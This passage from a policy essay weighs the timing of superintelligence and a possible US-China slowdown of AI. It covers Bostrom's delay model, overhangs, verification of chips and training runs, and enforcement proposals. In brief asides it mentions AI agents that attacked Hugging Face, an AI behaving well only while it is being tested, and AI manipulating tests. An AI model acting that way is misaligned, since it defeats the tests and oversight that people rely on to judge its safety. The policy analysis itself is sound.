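If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, so the launch point is a risk of 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent falls to this level in about eight months.

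The result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left and are equally likely to die in each year, which gives a rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. That implies 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent and thinks Bostrom's figure is too high by enough to matter. The next table compares the best delay at Bostrom's death rate with the best delay at the actual rate, using the same formula.

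| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in remaining risk | Best delay, Bostrom's death rate | Best delay, actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the actual death rate is clearly the better guide for the first several years. Much of the apparent case for delaying only a few months comes from overstating how many people would die during the delay.

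The best delay also depends on other assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. If people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it falls to zero. If safety research achieves nothing, waiting is pointless unless the danger is so great that developers should never launch.

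Bostrom's model also assumes that people mainly want to live as long as possible. Carlsmith doubts this, because people who wanted that should already be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and most people aren't.

### Counting future people

The calculations behind all these delays include only people alive now. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct. Carlsmith thinks that ignoring future people here would be a glaring moral omission, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

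If humanity's long-term survival is what matters most, the main drawback of delay is longer exposure to other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith supposes that these have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation over a century, or about 0.1 percent a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

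Bostrom's formula also applies here, with 0.1 percent in place of the death rate. If safety research still removes a tenth of the risk each year, developers should wait until the risk falls below 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that would take 29 years. Research probably wouldn't keep up that pace for so long, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If it removed only 2 percent of the risk each year, developers should launch once the risk fell to nearly 5 percent.

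Counting future people therefore supports a longer delay, but not waiting for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Carlsmith criticises people who would hold AI back until somebody proved it safe. He also thinks new dangers could weaken the case for delay. For example, if less advanced AI made it easier to build biological weapons, a long wait just before superintelligence could be very dangerous.

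### The presumption in favour of progress

Some people oppose a slowdown because new technology has usually made life better. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cost lives and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. This is partly Bostrom's argument, but it also draws on history, in which people have often feared inventions that turned out well. Nobody can list in advance all the good a new technology will do, either. A general habit of letting inventors go ahead may therefore work better than judging each invention separately.

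Grace replies that people can favour technology without wanting all of it. Refusing radioactive toothpaste, for example, doesn't make someone a Luddite. The historical argument also has a gap, because people could learn from their mistakes with cars and medicines only because those mistakes didn't kill everyone, and they might not get a second try if superintelligence went badly wrong.

But Grace's own examples partly support her opponents. To show that restraint is common, she mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. The ban is good evidence that governments can hold back a valuable technology, but it is also a reason to worry that they will do so for too long. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could slow useful products while doing nothing about the real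 dangers. Grace answers that even ignorant regulation is good at slowing things down. That is probably true, but clumsy rules might slow safety research and medicine as much as anything dangerous.

### A sudden jump afterwards

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose developers stop training more capable models for three years, but companies keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after three years developers would need only about 1/23 as much computing power to match today's performance. If they also had four times as many chips, their first new model could be as big an advance as using ninety times the computing power would bring today. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang.

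Bostrom fears that an overhang would cause an explosive advance when the pause ended, leaving people no chance to learn from the models in between. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on home computers and nobody could control them any more.

Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chips as well as training, and by raising the limits gradually. Research would also slow during a pause, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power. A speed limit is safer than a complete halt in this respect because it lets new models appear in small steps. But these measures work only while the agreement holds. If it collapsed after ten years, companies could use the whole overhang at once.

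### Who would gain?

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the worry that a slowdown would mostly hold back the most careful developers. As Grace summarises his argument, campaigners would have the most influence in the United States and at the friendliest companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would win. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), President Trump has similarly warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge.

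An agreement that everyone kept would remove much of this problem, but it could still shrink a careful developer's lead. Carlsmith thinks a slowdown might give authoritarian countries time to catch up, or require the leader to share secrets so that others could check its work.

Falling behind can sometimes be a developer's best choice. In one of Grace's models, one of two developers puts all its effort into speed. An AI built without any safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The faster developer is also slightly more likely than the careful one to misuse its success. But half of the careful developer's safety work helps both of them. The careful developer therefore does best by working entirely on safety, which gives it no chance of winning but makes its rival's victory much safer.

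This depends on the rival using the research, and on the rival's victory being only a little worse than one's own. In Grace's example, the rival spoils an otherwise good outcome only 5 percent of the time. If the rival's victory would probably mean a permanent dictatorship, the answer could be the opposite. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this.

A slowdown might also protect the leading companies from competition. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The Trump administration's complaint about "moat-digging" was similar. The companies do have something to gain, but their warnings could still be true, and if they are, the public would gain from a slowdown too.

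The design of the rules matters more than the companies' motives. Carlsmith points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and airlines can still choose between manufacturers. But Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. This is probably mainly because designing a jet costs so much, but the cost of proving it safe also makes it harder for new companies to compete.

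### The power to say no

Carlsmith's greatest worry about a slowdown is the power it could give to whoever enforces it. A national regulator poses little threat if it can only approve or reject what private companies build. But no neutral body has authority over both the United States and China. One country might enforce the limit through military dominance, or several might combine their work in a single project. Whoever ran that project would have both the most powerful AI and the right to stop everyone else from building a rival.

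Watching for secret research would be especially intrusive. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but a few researchers can work on better methods almost anywhere. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure of catching them would itself be extremely frightening.

Governments could divide enforcement of a slowdown among several independent bodies, make them publish their decisions and set a date when their powers expire. They could also accept imperfect enforcement, since a slowdown of a few years would not require finding every small project. An unrestrained race could concentrate power too, by giving one company or government an AI that nobody else could match. That risk is a good reply to anyone who thinks racing is safer for democracy, but a weaker defence of any particular slowdown, because emergency powers are easy to extend and the people who hold them would have the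 strongest reason to say that the danger continues.

A slowdown could also become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that there is a considerable chance that society would impose what amounts to an indefinite ban. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. When the time came to launch, people might decide to wait a little longer, then make the same choice the next time, much as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water.

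Grace doubts that a halt would be permanent. The rules on gene splicing were short-lived, which supports her view, but the NIH relaxed them because biologists had found that the danger was small. If researchers kept finding new dangers in AI, or could never determine how dangerous it is, governments might well keep the limits in place. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that anyone could enforce a permanent ban.

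### Building the brakes first

A slowdown has much less benefit if AI isn't very dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually over decades, as electricity did. They think people are unlikely to let an AI system control anything important until it has proved reliable at less important tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks than restrict AI to prevent speculative disasters.

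The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because nobody had decided to trust OpenAI's agents with such a task. But the agents did little damage and weren't trying to take over the world. Surveys of AI researchers, such as Grace's, don't settle the matter either, because expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects.

Carlsmith asks people who consider the danger silly what evidence would change their minds and what they would want to do then, rather than trying to persuade them. If they would want to slow down, they have a reason to create the means to do so in advance, which he calls "building the brakes". The brakes could include ways to monitor large data centres, tests for dangerous abilities and laws on who can order a halt.

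A simple example shows how much this could help. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being very dangerous and is otherwise safe. If it is dangerous, launching at once has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and three years of safety research would lower that chance to 20 percent. Up to 2.3 percent of the people now alive would die because of the delay.

| Policy | Expected loss from AI | Expected loss from waiting | Total |
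|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Always wait three years | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Wait only after a warning, with perfect tests | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Wait only after a warning, with tests that miss half the dangers | 3.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

In this example, waiting only when there is a warning is better than waiting every time, even if the tests are fairly poor. This would not hold if the tests missed nearly every danger, and an AI that recognised a test might behave well until it was over. Bostrom's own model includes safety tests, and he notes that their value also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

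Creating the means to slow AI development also carries some of the risks of a slowdown itself. A government that can halt development could abuse that power, for example by punishing a company that has criticised it. But inventing the tests, passing the laws and training the inspectors would be very difficult in the few months after a serious warning. Even Bostrom's plan to hurry now and pause briefly at the end depends on having these ready before the pause.

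## Could the United States and China make a slowdown hold?

The United States or China would struggle to sustain a slowdown if the other country's developers kept racing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. By early December their governments had agreed to talk about AI and to contact each other about AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down.

### What the two governments have agreed

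Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump wrote before the main talks that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He also wrote that China felt the same.

China's official list of results, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. The two countries set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

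A quick call over an incident channel could prevent retaliation if a group of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and the Chinese government took it for a deliberate attack. But the channel doesn't let either side check what the other is building. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

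Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

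Xinhua's report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. China may have agreed to more than it announced, but it would be hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement would also be hard to check, because an inspector might confirm that an officer has to approve each strike, but not that the officer does more than accept the computer's recommendation. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower statement of this kind, affirming that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

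Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls. It had already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. Foreign data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will divert them.

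In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared losing the race. The commentators expected tighter controls anyway, and they were right about the controls. From Washington's point of view, talks and controls are compatible, because a government can try to stay ahead and still want to avoid an accident. But a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a country trying to limit China's computing power would accept an equal limit on its own.

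### What inspectors could see

To keep to a slowdown, each country would need evidence about the other's chips, data centres and training runs. The table roughly summarises what the main methods for gathering it can do now.

| Method | What it can detect now | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Most new chips from the leading factories | Smuggled chips, and many of those China makes itself |
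| Watching data centres | Large sites and roughly how much power they use | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing |
| Inspecting training runs | The size of a declared project and what its records contain | Undeclared runs and carefully falsified records |
| Whistleblowers | A secret project of any size, if somebody talks | Projects whose staff are loyal, afraid or poorly informed |

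Chips are a good thing to track first because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best ones. An inspector at its factories could record each chip's serial number and later ask the buyer to show the chip. But millions of chips are already in use, and some can no longer be traced. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000.

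A chip's response time can also help to show where it is. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, confirmed that it had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the sender, because the signal has to travel both ways. Nvidia made the software optional, though, so a smuggler would not install it.

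Export controls both help and hinder this kind of checking. The new rule on end users will produce records that a later agreement could use. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. American sales records do not cover chips made in China.

Large data centres are much easier to find because they need power lines and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Since 2025, Epoch AI has used these images and building permits to estimate the power of some of the largest sites. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type introduced in 2022, uses about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site with 1,000 of them uses 1.4 megawatts, which is normal for a factory.

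Fortunately, a small site is also slow. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, which the largest runs of 2025 exceeded, would take about a month on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. On 1,000 of them, it would take about eight years. A country that linked many medium-sized sites would be harder to catch. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a developer could split a very large run among about two dozen sites. Satellite images also can't show whether a known data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

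To find that out, inspectors need access to the computers. The developer could save copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen segments of the training. If the results match, the developer probably did what it declared. If the developer falsified 1 percent of the segments, inspectors who reran 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. But this method would not reveal chips the developer never declared, and it might expose valuable secrets about how the developer trains its models. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

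The most thorough review of these methods is probably RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. It describes six largely independent approaches, which use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people such as inspectors and whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to get past all six. Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually verify rules on large AI projects while protecting most secrets, but nobody has yet built or properly tested some of the necessary devices.

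Whistleblowers could expose a secret project without any new technology. If a project employed 500 people, and each had a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one did so that year. But the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely secret for more than fifteen years despite having tens of thousands of staff. Many of them knew little about the programme as a whole, and all had good reason to be afraid of speaking out. Chinese AI researchers might be in a similar position.

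### How quickly would they have to catch a cheat?

No system would catch every breach, but a workable one needs to catch cheating before the cheat gains a lead that the other side can't close. How much time it has depends on how far apart the two sides are at the start, how fast the cheat gains ground and how long the other side takes to respond.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. Each month, China gains half a month's worth of normal progress on the United States, so it would catch up in a year. American leaders could accept a tie but not second place. If they need three months after finding the breach to agree on what happened and get American companies back to full speed, they have to find it within nine months.

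China would have less time if the United States cheated. Suppose that Chinese leaders believe they could never close a gap of more than nine months. They are already six months behind, so falling another three months behind would bring them to that limit. The United States would need six months to gain that much by cheating. If China needs three of those months to respond, it has to detect the cheating within the first three.

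In general, the honest side has to discover the cheating within

*L*/*g* − *R* months

where *L* is the progress it can afford to lose, *g* is the progress the cheat gains each month and *R* is the number of months the honest side needs to respond. The table applies this to cheating at different speeds.

| How the other side cheats | Progress gained per month | Time for the US to catch China | Time for China to catch the US |
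|---|---|---|---|
| A small hidden project | 0.1 months | 57 months | 27 months |
| Full speed in secret | 0.5 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Twice full speed, with AI improving itself | 1.5 months | 1 month | None |

The top row is encouraging because a project small enough to hide may advance so slowly that inspectors have years to find it. The bottom row is more dangerous. If AI systems could greatly speed up the work of building their successors, even perfect inspections might not give China enough warning, because the United States would be too far ahead to catch before China had finished responding. An agreement would therefore be easier to keep if it began before AI reached that point.

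The same inspections could also satisfy one government but not the other. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each month of finding full-speed cheating, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding it within nine months but only a 49 percent chance within three. China might need inspectors less, though, because American AI companies leak a good deal to journalists and their employees can speak out with less fear than their Chinese counterparts.

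Both countries could gain time by preparing to respond faster. If each could return to full speed in one month instead of three, it would have two more months to catch the other cheating. But the same preparations would make it easier for companies to cheat.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

Catching a cheat is useful only if something then happens to it. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ in what that would be.

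The first approach uses trade. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who write about AI and law, believe that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. Chips are the obvious thing to restrict, because American controls already limit China's supply. The threat works only if the United States would lift the restrictions once China agreed, which is difficult when many American politicians want them to be permanent. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-technology products.

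Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree in advance on when to slow AI development. Shlomit Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a permanent limit on the pace of development is unrealistic, but that neither government gains from losing control of an AI that can copy itself or help somebody make a biological weapon. The two countries would choose warning signs that appear before the danger does. Her suggestions include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

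She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and the penalties severe enough that neither side would choose it. International rules on money laundering offer one example. The Financial Action Task Force, where she chaired a risk group, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of doing business there. But most of Wagman's warning signs would first appear inside a company, and a government that wanted to keep going could hide them, or argue that a sudden jump in a test score meant nothing.

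A cap on computing power is easier to define. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. People could continue to use existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so smaller groups of chips pose little threat by themselves.

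The MIRI draft would probably be the most effective of the four at preventing superintelligence if countries kept to it, but it goes much further than a slowdown. It would also ban research into more efficient training methods, and enforcing that ban would require the kind of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening.

The last proposal doesn't need an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue that countries can deter one another from racing by threatening sabotage. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs by hacking, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think the great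 powers are already in this position.

This has the advantage of not requiring countries to trust each other. But a large training run is much harder to interpret than a nuclear attack, because it could be the start of a bid for dominance or just an attempt to build a better chatbot. Countries might attack too early out of fear, or too late because they weren't sure. Sabotage may also achieve little. In the example above, an attack that set the cheat back three months would cancel out six months of cheating at full speed, but only two months if AI was speeding up its own development.

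| Design | Who would bear most of the cost | What would happen on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions (Salib and Goldstein) | Chinese developers, and American companies that sell to China | Presumably, restrictions would return or tighten |
| Warning signs and brakes (Wagman) | Whoever reached a warning sign first, probably an American company | A penalty large enough to make cheating a bad choice |
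| Cap on computing power (MIRI) | Developers of the most capable models, and people who want better ones | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Any country that raced ahead, and everyone if the conflict spread | Hacking, then attacks on data centres |

Trade restrictions are the most believable penalty, because the United States has already used them and they carry less risk of war. But they work slowly, because a country cut off from new chips can use its old ones for years. They might deter cheating, but they could not stop a determined cheat within the nine months in the example. The threat of sabotage, which would exist whether or not an agreement mentioned it, could work faster, but a government might not dare to carry it out. A workable agreement would probably use warning signs to decide when to slow down, chip counts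 as evidence, and trade restrictions as the first penalty.

### Would China accept second place?

Many sceptics doubt that China would sign anything that preserved the American lead, as a speed limit would. If the United States is six months ahead and both countries slow to half speed, China will need a year to reach where the United States is today. Chinese leaders could see such an agreement as a way to make a temporary lead permanent.

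A fixed ceiling on capability would be better for China, because it would let followers catch up. This makes it easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. One possible compromise is a series of ceilings, each staying in place until both countries have met a safety standard. American companies would keep their lead most of the time but could not extend it without limit.

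China might also accept second place if the alternative was worse, as Japan did with its battleships in 1922. If Chinese leaders believed American AI was about to improve itself much faster than theirs, they might find a six-month gap attractive. But Japan eventually abandoned the treaty, so a lasting agreement would probably have to offer China a way to catch up.

### Could Washington keep its word?

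Trump has given mixed signals. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, and spoke in favour of minimum guardrails the same day. Members of his cabinet have disagreed about chip controls. The House has passed a bill to restrict remote access to American chips, and senators have proposed further limits on sales to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the truce between the two countries.

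A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a later president could withdraw from it, as presidents did from two of the main nuclear treaties. An agreement that needs only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers did, is easier to reach, though it may also be easier to withdraw from.

China's government can make a decision without worrying about the next election, but its promises are harder to trust. If a Chinese company secretly broke an agreement with its government's approval, it would have much less to fear from courts, newspapers and its own employees than an American company would. American leaders are therefore likely to insist on inspections inside China, which Chinese leaders may see as spying.

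### Better methods on the same chips

A limit on chips doesn't stop developers from finding ways to use them more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, then after four years a developer that stayed within a fixed cap could do what would have taken 64 times as much computing power at the start. To hold AI at a constant level, the United States and China would have to keep lowering the cap, and before long they would be regulating machines that many universities own.

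This objection is very strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a slowdown. Epoch AI has found that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Better methods multiply its effect by about 2.8 a year, for a combined increase of nearly thirteenfold. If a cap held computing power fixed, only the 2.8-fold gain from better methods would remain. If AI improves by the same amount with each doubling of the combined effect, the cap would slow progress to about 40 percent of its usual speed. Progress might be somewhat slower still, because research on better methods would slow down too.

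These figures describe a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over and find better methods much faster, a cap on chips will slow progress less. The two countries would then also need to limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, and an inspector cannot easily tell this use from others.

### Safety without slowing down

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du think the two countries should cooperate on safety, a more modest aim than a slowdown. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States fears that China will catch up and China fears falling further behind. But the United States can gain from cooperating on safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. If an AI system starts an attack that spreads through shared software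 and other countries' networks, both governments will want to contain it quickly.

This is much closer to what Trump and Xi have agreed so far, and it may be the most that either will accept for now. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September summit that the leaders would make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The two countries can easily agree to prevent misuse by criminals because neither has to give up its place in the race.

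But Zhang and Du's plan would do little about the danger that worries Amodei and Pachocki, because a hotline would not give alignment researchers more time. Wagman's plan would go further, because both sides would commit to slowing down if certain warning signs appeared. However, the two governments have not yet defined a minimum guardrail, so they are a long way from agreeing on warning signs.

Modest cooperation could still make a slowdown easier later. The incident channel will require the two governments to decide what counts as a serious incident, which would help them choose warning signs. They could also try out inspections where there is little to lose, such as by letting each other monitor one data centre that trains only small models. Each could cheat as a test, to see how long the other's inspectors took to notice.
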